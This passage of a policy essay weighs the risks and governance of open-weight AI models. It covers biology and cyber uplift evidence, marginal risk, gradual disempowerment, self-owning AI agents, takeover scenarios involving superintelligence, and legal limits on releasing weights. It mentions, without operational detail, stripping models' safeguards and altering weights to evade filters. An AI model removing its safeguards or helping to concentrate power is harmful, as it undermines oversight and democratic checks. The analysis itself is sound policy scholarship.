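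A dangerous ability does not necessarily lead to harm, and the best experiment on whether it does is in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions for the experiments or told them which materials to use.

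On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be chance. People with AI did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Participants with AI did tend to get further before they failed, and at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of them succeeded than participants without it. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold improvement, but it could easily have missed a smaller one that would matter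 if many people tried.

The models in the trial often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. On written tests, however, AI models had outperformed experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and answering questions about failed experiments by December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Written tests don't measure whether a novice can ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and keep steady hands, all of which laboratory work requires.

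The trial used closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to how much an equally capable open model would help a novice once its safeguards were removed. They are a poorer guide to what a trained biologist could do with AI, and to the models of late 2026, which may make fewer mistakes.

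### Evidence on cyberattacks

Hacking has fewer physical steps, so a model's skill translates into harm more directly. Early evidence came mostly from tests of knowledge. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) cites a test in which DeepSeek's open R1 model correctly answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about attack methods. Like the written biology tests, it is weak evidence of whether a model can carry out an attack.

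AISI's simulated attack on a company network comes closer to a real attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the simulation. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. The testers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out such a long plan. The simulation had no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that did well in it might still fail against a real bank.

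Evidence from actual crimes is harder to interpret. De Gregorio describes Xanthorox AI, a cyberattack system that appeared on criminal forums in early 2025 and runs on private servers. This is evidence of demand among criminals, but not of successful attacks. Relying largely on security analyses by AI companies, Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real operations. Nobody keeps comparable records for open models that people run themselves, and De Gregorio notes that investigators struggle to trace an attack to a particular open model. A shortage of documented cases would therefore be weak evidence that criminals avoid open models.

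### What one more release adds

A dangerous ability does not by itself justify withholding a model, since people may already have that ability. Researchers ask about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and other tools. For example, before GLM-5.2 was released, an attacker could have used Claude Opus 4.6, which was about as good as GLM-5.2 at AISI's shorter hacking tasks, unless Anthropic stopped him. He could also have downloaded DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model that no company could withdraw.

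An attacker who could already use Opus without Anthropic noticing gained little from the release of GLM-5.2 except a lower price. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost at $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6. The release most helped attackers whom a closed provider would have stopped and whose plans were too difficult for V4-Pro. Nobody knows how many such attackers exist, and the marginal risk depends mainly on that number. A fair estimate of the risk would also subtract the attacks that GLM-5.2 helps defenders prevent.

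The estimated risk of releasing an open model can depend on which models it is compared with. GLM-5.2 added no new ability compared with the best closed models, but it made an existing ability available without supervision. Compared with older open models, it added ability and gave some users a reason to attempt attacks they would not have tried before. A developer who compares a new open model only with the best closed ones will always find the risk small as long as open models trail closed ones.

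Small increases in risk can also add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Once GLM-5.2 is public, it becomes part of the baseline for judging Kimi K3, which then becomes part of the baseline for the next model. If each of ten releases raised the number of serious attacks by 10%, every developer could call its own contribution modest, but attacks would rise to about 2.6 times the original number. Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge one developer's decision, but a government also has to track the total risk from all releases.

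### Defenders, bottlenecks and past alarms

Security teams can use open models too. Hugging Face did so after closed models refused to help it during an attack. AISI also needs access to weights for some of its safety research. AI can also find software flaws before criminals use them. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google's Big Sleep tool reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in 2025.

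A software company that finds a flaw can send the repair to every customer, which gives defenders an advantage over attackers. But The Intelligence Curse points to old software in organisations with little technical expertise, especially where it controls physical equipment. A water company that last updated its systems ten years ago gains little from new repairs because it doesn't install them. An open model could therefore make small utilities less safe even if it makes large technology firms safer.

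Biology is less favourable to defenders. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that finds attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. Immune systems can't be patched like software, and clinical testing delays new vaccines. But attackers in biology also face the difficulties that defeated most people in the trial, whereas a hacker can try again in minutes. The argument that defenders have AI too is therefore strongest for software, while the argument that attackers fail at the physical steps is strongest for biology. Neither is very reassuring about a future model that could guide a novice through laboratory work as well as a good teacher.

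Sceptics also point to the earlier alarm over GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of the model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It published the weights that November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse, and the release did not lead to the flood of deceptive text it had feared. Hong and colleagues' result is another reason to be cautious about inferring danger from test scores. But models that can break into networks differ greatly from GPT-2, so the false alarm over GPT-2 does not show that warnings about these models are also wrong.

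These replies concern the third link, serious harm. They do less to weaken the political links after it, because the public can demand protection from a danger it overestimates. Hammond cites an estimate that fear of flying caused 1,600 additional road deaths in the year after the September 11, 2001 attacks. People who think the risks of AI are exaggerated therefore have a particular reason to fear a single dramatic attack, since the reaction could do more harm than the attack itself.

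Restricting open models would not remove that danger, because an attack with a closed model could cause the same panic. But the government's response could depend on which kind of model the attackers used. Officials can order the company behind a closed service to fix it. If the attackers used an open model, the government can protect the likely targets or search for people who have copies, and the search would require much more intrusive powers.

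### Whether emergency powers outlast the emergency

Hammond's main example is the American response to September 11. He writes that the security measures remain in place and that governments have turned some of them against domestic threats. The record only partly supports this. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks. From 2006, the National Security Agency used one of the act's provisions, with a secret court's approval, to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned about this only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

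A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme, and Congress voted the next month to end it. The provision itself lapsed in 2020. The rule that made air passengers take off their shoes, introduced after a failed bombing in December 2001, ended in July 2025. Much of the rest survives, including the Department of Homeland Security and the federal agency that screens passengers.

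France declared a state of emergency on the night of November 13, 2015, when terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. This let officials order house searches and confine people to their homes without first asking a judge. Within weeks they had confined about two dozen climate activists, who had no connection with the attacks, ahead of a United Nations conference. Parliament extended the emergency six times and let it end in November 2017. By then it had put weaker versions of several powers into ordinary law, such as house searches that a judge had to approve in advance. Parliament first gave the main provisions an expiry date, then made them permanent in 2021.

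In both countries, some powers outlasted the emergency and governments used them for purposes that few people had in mind after the attacks. But both countries kept their elections and courts and gave up some of the most intrusive measures. So the last link only partly holds for established democracies, and two cases cannot show how often it holds in weaker ones.

Cheap AI could make such powers harder to give up. In 2001 a government could store far more messages than its staff could read, and AI removes much of that limit. Hammond cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that the American federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraphs made distant officials easier to monitor. A government that could read everyone's messages would also be much more likely to find a leaker like Snowden before he reached a journalist.

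## Whether citizens keep bargaining power when AI does the work

Even a government that could read everyone's messages would need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and citizens have often won rights by threatening to stop. If AI takes over most of the work, including the army's, citizens may lose that bargaining power even if nobody plans a coup.

### When rulers needed many people

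*Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper in International Studies Quarterly by Morgan MacInnes and co-authors, examines the history behind this worry, tracing how competition and technology shape the internal structure of states. As the essayist Rudolf Laine summarises it, power spread when the decisive weapons needed many users and became concentrated when they needed few. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite had good weapons. Iron could arm many people, and rulers came to depend on them. Armoured knights concentrated power again, until mass-produced firearms made large armies important. Western democracies built most of their institutions in the age of firearms, when states also relied increasingly on skilled workers for their wealth.

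The evidence on iron supports only part of this. Bronze was about 12% tin, which the eastern Mediterranean got mainly from what is now Afghanistan. According to *Blood and Iron*, after a region switched to iron, the number of separate political units in a given area more than doubled. Cheap iron weapons seem to have broken up large powers, but a small kingdom can be as despotic as a large one, so the number of kingdoms doesn't show whether ordinary people gained a say.

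*The Perils of Modern Arms* describes a study of countries outside Western Europe from 1850 to 2010. Modern weapons let governments do without mass armies, so they had less reason to offer democratic concessions in return for taxes and conscripts. Where weapons gave the state a larger advantage over its people, there was less democracy and more violent repression.

Still, rulers can need people without giving them power. The Soviet Union depended on millions of workers and conscripts, and plantation owners depended on slaves. People gain bargaining power only if they can withhold their cooperation and act together. A democracy can also survive when one of these needs fades. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both remained democracies, though they still needed workers and taxpayers. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that expensive weapons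 did not bring back aristocracy partly because only states whose inhabitants believed in the state could afford enough of them. It also suggests that this probably won't continue.

### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Laine and Luke Drago explain in *The Intelligence Curse* why rulers might neglect people whose work they no longer need. In their account, companies first stop hiring junior staff because AI can do the work, then lay off increasingly senior staff. Once AI produces most of the wealth, rulers no longer profit from educating and caring for ordinary people. A kind ruler could still fund schools, but a country that closed them would no longer fall behind rivals with better-educated workers.

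*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the state together. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems cannot run without human work. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

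Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee, for example, because customers have money, and most customers have money because they can do useful work. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI replaces workers, people lose their wages, and without some other income they also lose their influence over what the economy produces.

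Citizens could lose bargaining power without anyone wanting them to. A firm that has people check every decision loses business to a firm that lets AI decide. Governments tax and regulate human work more heavily than AI, which makes replacing workers even cheaper. Students avoid training for jobs they expect AI to take, so employers find fewer qualified people and turn to AI sooner. The companies that profit can spend some of the money persuading politicians and the public not to interfere.

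Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of an economy that eventually serves mostly AI operations. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food or energy because AI systems outbid them for land and electricity. A liberal should worry about relative disempowerment too, because even comfortable people depend on their government's goodwill once they can no longer influence it.

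*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind depend on uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while employers still needed people for a fifth of the work, those people could strike. The objection limits the argument but doesn't refute it, because a long pause in progress is also an assumption.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that human work would lose its value if AI did everything better. Suppose an AI copy can do a shop's accounts in one hour and a person needs four. If processors are scarce and the copy could earn $100 an hour designing chips, the shop must pay $100 to use it, so the person can charge up to $25 an hour and still compete. But if a company can run another copy for $1 an hour, the price of the accounts falls to about $1 and the person earns about 25 cents an hour.

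Human wages therefore depend on whether AI labour stays scarce, as well as on how good it is. The reason for the scarcity also matters. If electricity or land limits the number of AI copies, AI companies will bid up the price of these necessities, and a wage of $25 may not go far.

### How far AI revenue resembles oil revenue

Drago and Laine compare a country that gets its income from AI to one that gets it from oil. A government funded by oil has less need for productive, cooperative taxpayers and may neglect them. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to make sure citizens are represented.

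*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that governments should tax AI before they lose any reason to care for displaced workers. But the paper exaggerates when it says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and are better examples of countries where citizens live comfortably but have little political power.

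The comparison depends on what makes oil income politically unusual. Political scientists call a country that lives on such income a rentier state. Ross, in *Politics of the resource curse*, traces the modern term to Hossein Mahdavy, who applied it in 1970 to states that receive substantial rents (income from owning something scarce) from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi later added that the money goes directly to the state and that only a few people produce it. Most published studies find that oil damages politics, but some credible ones find no effect, or an effect only under certain conditions.

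Goldstein and Salib reply that a country with privately owned AI would not fit Beblawi's definition, because most of its wealth would come from production at home. The government would tax citizens who own AI, and those owners could refuse to pay or threaten to shut production down, much as workers can strike today. Goldstein and Salib also point to Norway, which has a large, partly nationalised oil industry and a responsive government. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, so it is better evidence that established institutions can survive such wealth than that they can emerge alongside it.

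The Carnegie Endowment (2017) notes that oil is the easiest industry to tax, and that the high initial investment encourages state ownership. Frontier AI also needs enormous investment, and a government can easily find a data centre. But an AI company can move its profits abroad or build its next data centre there, while an oil field can't be moved. This gives the owners of AI more bargaining power against the government than the owners of an oil field have.

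A state-owned data centre that sold AI services to foreigners and employed a few hundred people would fit Beblawi's definition closely. So the reply is strongest for a large country whose private AI companies serve customers at home. It is weaker for a country with no AI industry, which might lose its income from wages and have no AI profits to tax.

### Why an elected leader pays for public goods

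Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that if AI displaced most workers, a majority would vote for redistribution to avoid starving. The government could tax AI companies and give the money to citizens, who would remain the economy's main customers.

They support this with selectorate theory, which explains a leader's spending by the number of supporters he needs to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a formal role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the members of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep him in office. In a democracy with majority rule, the winning coalition is just over half the voters. In a dictatorship with sham elections, the selectorate may include every adult, while the winning coalition is a few generals and officials.

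In a hypothetical country of 1,000,000 adults, clean water for everyone costs $100 million, and each adult values it at $500. The leader could instead give $500 in cash to each supporter he needs.

| Supporters the leader needs | Cost of paying them $500 each | Cost of clean water for all | Cheaper for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.5 million | $100 million | Cash |
| 200,000 | $100 million | $100 million | No difference |
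| 500,001 | About $250 million | $100 million | Clean water |

A dictator who needs 1,000 supporters saves $99.5 million by paying them instead of cleaning the water, while an elected leader who needs a majority saves about $150 million by cleaning the water instead of paying supporters. Neither result changes if the money comes from taxing AI instead of wages. On this theory, citizens keep their influence as long as the leader needs support from half of them to stay in office.

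The theory gives less reason to expect broad income support, though. Cash for displaced workers benefits only the people who receive it, so its cost rises with every recipient. In a country of 1,000,000 adults, giving everyone $500 would cost $500 million, while giving it to a bare majority would cost about half as much. A leader who cared only about staying in power might therefore leave out nearly half the population. Real politicians can't be sure who will vote for them, which is one reason for broader programmes. But a minority whose labour nobody needs would still depend heavily on its constitutional rights.

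Money may not keep people loyal to liberal institutions either. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why benefits and income transfers have failed to stop workers displaced by technology from drifting toward populism, and suggests that some jobs provide status and purpose as well as income. If so, a majority could win generous payments and still elect someone who promises to ignore the courts.

### Four patterns of ownership

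Goldstein and Salib add that democratic politics might differ greatly depending on who owns the AI. They list four possibilities: one dominant system owned by the government, a few companies with similar systems, many cheap models that are nearly as good as the best, and AI agents that own themselves.

A single AI system run by the government would be the most like an oil field, because the state would collect the income directly and no private owner could bargain by refusing to pay tax. Citizens would still have their votes, but most households might live on payments from the government they were voting on. Officials who could stop a critic's payments would have a lot of power over her, particularly if no private employer needed her work.

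If a few companies competed to supply AI, the government would need their taxes and could switch suppliers if one refused to cooperate. But the power to withhold taxes or cooperation would belong to the companies' owners. If 1,000 people held most of the shares, they would gain the leverage that millions of workers had lost. Goldstein and Salib's point about a tax strike shows that the state would depend on somebody, but not that it would depend on ordinary citizens.

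They answer that a majority could tax such owners heavily or, if one company owned all the AI, expropriate it and share out the proceeds. They consider this stable as long as a small minority of voters produces most of the wealth. It may be less stable than they think, because a government that seizes the company and keeps it has created the single state system. Voters could avoid this by having the company's shares distributed among citizens, but they would have to prevail over an owner with a lot of money to spend on politics.

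Many cheap, capable models would give citizens the strongest position, and open weights are the most direct way to provide them. But people who own a good model can't necessarily earn a living from it. If everyone can download the same translation model, nobody can charge much for translation. Customers save money, and the profits go to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as processors, electricity, land or a trusted brand. To have bargaining power as taxpayers, citizens would need to own some of those things too.

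If AI agents owned themselves, they would sell their labour and use the earnings to buy energy and computing power. The government would then depend on the agents for taxes, which they could threaten to withhold. People would get no dividends from AI and might have to compete with it for electricity. They would keep any land they owned and, under suitable rules on whether AIs may vote, their control of elections. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI agents with little wealth might also want redistribution. People would then have an ally, though they might not understand its aims very well.

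### If nobody can enforce the result of an election

In all four cases, votes protect citizens only if a leader who loses an election has to leave. If AI can replace the soldiers and officials who would stop obeying a leader who stayed, he no longer needs 500,001 supporters. He may need only the few people who control the machines, and the cheapest policy is then to pay them and neglect everyone else.

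Property rights have the same weakness. A retired teacher with shares in an AI company gets her dividend because a court can make the company pay. If a ruler can ignore the court, wide ownership does not protect her. Goldstein and Salib rely on property rights strong enough to let citizens own AI and on a majority strong enough to expropriate a company. A constitution can allow both, for instance by requiring that expropriation serve a public purpose and be fairly compensated, but somebody has to enforce those limits on the government too.

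Acemoglu and Robinson have a theory of why elites accept democracy. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can promise to share their wealth, but nobody believes they will keep the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor a vote makes the promise credible, because the vote is hard to take back. If AI made revolt impossible, the rich would no longer have this reason to extend the vote, and they could find it easier to take away.

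Goldstein and Salib aren't sure that revolt will become impossible, because new technology could also put powerful weapons in ordinary citizens' hands. Citizens would then still be able to threaten the state, but liberals can hardly welcome this, because Bostrom expected such easily obtained weapons to require mass surveillance.

Michael Dickens takes the opposite view to Goldstein and Salib. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would by "strong default" end liberal democracy, even if it obeyed its owners perfectly and a democracy had built it. In his example, DARPA, the American military research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the project decides to seize power. The president can't use the army to capture the data centres because the AI can defeat it, and DARPA can ignore any law Congress passes ordering it to hand over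 control.

Dickens thinks democracy might survive if AI progressed slowly and many people had comparable systems. He doubts this will happen, because running the best models takes a lot of hardware, developers have reasons not to share them, and sharing increases the risk of misuse. The other possibility is an AI that refuses orders to violate people's rights, but democracy would then depend on that AI and the few people who had trained it. The law could require developers to make the training public and open to audit, but Dickens admits it is not obvious how such laws would work.

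Goldstein and Salib consider it unlikely that anyone would gain this kind of control. They were answering a related argument, that AI could make one set of values permanent. That argument depends on an institution gaining uncontested military and economic dominance. No institution has ever had such dominance, and liberal constitutions divide power partly to prevent it. But history is limited evidence, since no earlier ruler could replace workers, officials and soldiers with machines. Dickens's argument also has a gap, because he mostly assumes that one group gets decisively ahead before anyone can respond. In late 2026, several companies had comparable models, and none could defeat an army.

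The disagreement therefore depends largely on how fast a lead could grow. If Davidson's estimate of three years' progress in four months is roughly right, an election every few years would be a poor defence. If AI replaces people over decades, voters would have many chances to respond, and Goldstein and Salib's argument is much stronger.

### What open models could restore

Open models help citizens do more for themselves, but they don't necessarily make a ruler more dependent on them. Suppose every worker had a capable open model and went on strike. The ruler could run the same model on his own hardware to keep the factories and tax offices going. The strike would hurt him only if the workers had something the model couldn't supply, such as specialised knowledge, physical skills or control of the machines.

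Drago and Laine want people's local knowledge to remain an advantage over AI for as long as possible. They favour tools that help people work over agents that replace them, and models that a small business can easily retrain on its own knowledge. A repair firm that has worked on the same town's boilers for thirty years knows things that no AI company has in its training data. With an open model, it could use that knowledge without handing it to a supplier that might become a competitor. But once the firm's records are good enough to train an AI to do its staff's work, a buyer of the firm may not need the staff.

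Drago and Laine thought this period might last for years. In 2025 they calculated that, on the trend of the time, it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. That now looks too long. The usual estimate in 2025 was that the length of task AI could complete doubled about every seven months, but in May 2026 AISI put the doubling time at 4.2 months. At that rate, the same progress would take a little over four years. Drago and Laine expected AI to take longer to master vaguer work that depends on local context.

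After that, they expect people's economic role to shift from labour towards ownership and directing AI. Open weights would help by preventing a few developers from monopolising the models. Citizens would still need a share in the hardware, or in businesses that use it, to have an income the government wanted to tax. They could get that share through savings, public investment funds or redistribution, and open models could help them organise to demand it. All three are easier to establish while employers and armies still need people.

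## What a legal limit on open release involves

People can use open models to organise, investigate or compete only if the law lets developers publish them. A law against publishing some models would give officials power over who may have a technology. Liberals should therefore hold such a law to the same tests as any other restriction, even if its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe.

### Four tests for a restriction

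John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. He applied this harm principle to the sale of poisons. He thought a ban would be right if people bought poison only to commit murder, but because it also had innocent uses, he preferred warning labels and a register in which the seller recorded who bought what, and why. He also warned that governments abuse the power to prevent crimes more easily than the power to punish them.

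The harm principle rules out banning open release to protect domestic companies from competition or the public from unwelcome opinions. It could permit a ban on publishing a model that would let a novice make a pandemic virus. But Mill's register of poison buyers would work less well for model weights, because someone who downloads a model, unlike someone who buys arsenic, can copy it for people who haven't signed the register.

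Liberals also put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. With most products, a government can wait for accidents and then order a recall. It can't recall a published model, so proof that came from a massacre would come too late. The government can still bear the burden if pre-release test results count as proof.

The restriction should also be the mildest one that works. If screening DNA orders would stop an engineered virus, a government has less reason to restrict the model that describes it. A severe measure that doesn't work also fails this test. Suppose a six-month delay in publishing a model costs society $10 billion in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the delay removes the whole danger, it is worthwhile once release would add more than a 1% chance of catastrophe. If foreign developers publish similar models anyway, so that the delay removes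 only a tenth of the danger, the threshold rises to 10%. These numbers are invented, and counting the value of freedom itself would raise the threshold further.

Finally, an independent court should be able to review the decision. This requires the government to publish the rule and give its reasons, and the court to decide before the delay becomes a ban in practice.

In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal proposes a similar standard. He would block a release only on clear evidence both that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Otherwise he would regulate each party for what it controls, much as the law sets safety standards for carmakers, licenses drivers and holds bars responsible for serving drunk customers. By July 2026 he had seen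 no public evidence that an open-weight model met his standard for blocking, though he thought one eventually would.

A ban above a capability threshold could pass these tests if the threshold were narrow. For example, the law might forbid publishing a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Before judging a model, testers would have to remove its safeguards and retrain it, as a determined criminal would. They would also have to leave a safety margin, because people often make a model more capable after its release by attaching better tools to it. That margin would ban some harmless models, and widening it would weaken the government's claim to have chosen the mildest effective measure.

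### Where a ban could take hold

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. A government could act at five points, which require very different amounts of monitoring.

| Point of control | What a ban there can stop | Monitoring it needs | What copies abroad do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
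| Developer | Publication of new domestic models | Tests of models from a few large developers | Foreign developers can publish equivalents |
| Hosting site | Easy public downloads | Checks on uploaded files, including altered copies | Users turn to foreign sites and file-sharing networks |
| Cloud provider | Large-scale use on rented processors | Records of who rents processors and what they run | Users can rent from a provider in another country |
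| User's machine | Private use and sharing | Searches of personal computers, or software that scans them | Users can download a deleted model again |
| Border | Licensed exports, and imports by law-abiding firms | Export licences, or inspection of internet traffic | A copy can cross on a portable drive |

A rule for developers intrudes least on the public. Few organisations can train a frontier model, and officials can test it before anyone else has a copy. But the rule doesn't cover models from countries without a similar one.

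Krikorian (2026) makes a broader objection in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the industry letter in favour of open weights. He argues that a company can cut off only its own customers, because that power comes from its contract with them, and that the people whom critics of open release fear "were never customers". He adds that the developers of the strongest open models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral, are mostly beyond Washington's reach.

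Krikorian is right about a gang that already runs Kimi K3 on its own servers, but his argument depends on the gang having a good open model. Without one, it would have to sign up with a company, steal a model or manage without. The AI companies' security reports that Bengio and colleagues drew on suggest that some criminals do sign up. Krikorian's argument is therefore strong against restricting abilities that open models already have, but much weaker against restricting the first release of a model with new abilities.

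A hosting site can block an exact copy of a forbidden file by its digital fingerprint. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and popular models have many thousands of variants, so the site would have to decide which variants still counted as the forbidden model. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises the same problem for a ban on Chinese models, using the examples of a model that an American start-up had improved and a version later hosted in Europe.

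Cloud providers are better placed to enforce a limit, because the largest models need a lot of hardware. According to Krikorian, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, more than ten times the memory of a laptop with 128 gigabytes, so many users would have to rent processors. But the provider could not easily tell which model a customer was running without inspecting work the customer may want to keep private. A milder rule would make providers record the identity of anyone who rents a very large number of processors. This resembles Mill's register, which works better for processors than for weights because nobody can copy a processor.

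A ban on private possession would be much worse than a limit on release. Large models don't fit on ordinary computers, so police searching laptops would mostly find small models, which are usually the least dangerous. Even to find those, the state would need the kind of surveillance that liberals fear a catastrophe would bring. Only Bostrom's worst case, a tool for mass killing that anyone could run at home, would come close to justifying this. That case may become more likely as developers learn to get the same performance from smaller models.

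A government can control foreign access to a hosted service much more easily than to a downloaded file. The US Commerce Department's export-control order of June 2026 required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (National Law Review, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable returned on July 1 with more safeguards, but in July Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions.

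The department gave this order in an unpublished letter, and nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. However serious the danger was, outsiders could not judge whether the order was necessary or whether a milder measure would have worked. Supporters of open weights can fairly cite it as an example of the power they want to limit.

Import bans have a different weakness, which is that criminals could still download the models. American officials considered several measures against Chinese open models in 2025 and 2026. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one would have let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another would have used the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which could have cut off American access without a licence.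 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed a ban on business use in a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, arguing that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would therefore restrain the people who obey it and protect American AI companies from competition. A government worried about hidden flaws or spying could more reasonably keep the models out of its own sensitive systems.

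A ban would be most effective if the few countries with frontier developers agreed on one. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. If Washington and Beijing both stopped their developers from publishing the most dangerous models, they could cover most of the frontier without monitoring anyone's computer. Just Security doubts that restricting the spread of AI can succeed when people on every continent adapt and improve open models. That is a good objection to restrictions on existing models, but it has less force against an agreement on new ones, since far fewer groups can train a frontier model than can adapt one.

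### Whether publishing weights is speech

American courts would also have to decide whether a ban violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. They faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to put strong encryption software on the internet, where foreigners could download it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In May 1999, a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the government's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech in advance. The majority reasoned that programmers exchange ideas through source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and lacked adequate court review. But the majority stressed that it was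 not treating all software as speech. A few months later, the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the larger panel never ruled.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In April 2000, another appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code because it communicates ideas about programming. The judges added that code also performs functions, which the government may have good reason to regulate. The rules had changed by then, and the court sent the case back to the lower court without striking them down. Neither case therefore established an unlimited right to publish software.

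It is less clear that the First Amendment protects model weights than that it protects source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly give instructions to machines. A programmer could learn how Bernstein's encryption worked by reading his program, but would learn little from reading the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights.

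This argument is strong but not conclusive. People can't read the groove of a vinyl record either, and a law against selling protest songs on vinyl would plainly restrict speech. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a good claim to be speech because developers make them from human expression. If courts agreed, they would apply their most demanding test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot can state an opinion that neither its user nor anyone at its developer holds, so it is hard to say which person is speaking. The article still accepts that some AI laws could violate the First Amendment.

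The reason for a ban would probably matter a great deal. A court could uphold a ban on publishing models that break into computer networks by treating it as a rule about what the models do, whereas a ban on models that praise a foreign government or criticise the American one would be about ideas. Researchers should also remain free to publish papers about a model whose weights they may not release.

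In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Protections modeled on the Bernstein opinion would require officials to follow published criteria and decide by a fixed date. To keep a model off the internet after that, officials would have to go to court and prove their case. These protections would give liberals most of what they want from the argument that weights are speech, even if the courts rejected that argument.

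Some American states have begun to protect computing directly. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires any government restriction on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. This comes close to writing the burden of proof and the mildest-means test into law. But a state law cannot stop Congress from banning a release, and preventing mass murder is clearly a compelling public interest.

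### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act allows developers to publish weights. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, inform companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share them, and if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

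The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. Nobody can recall an open model, so the useful duties are those the developer fulfils before release.

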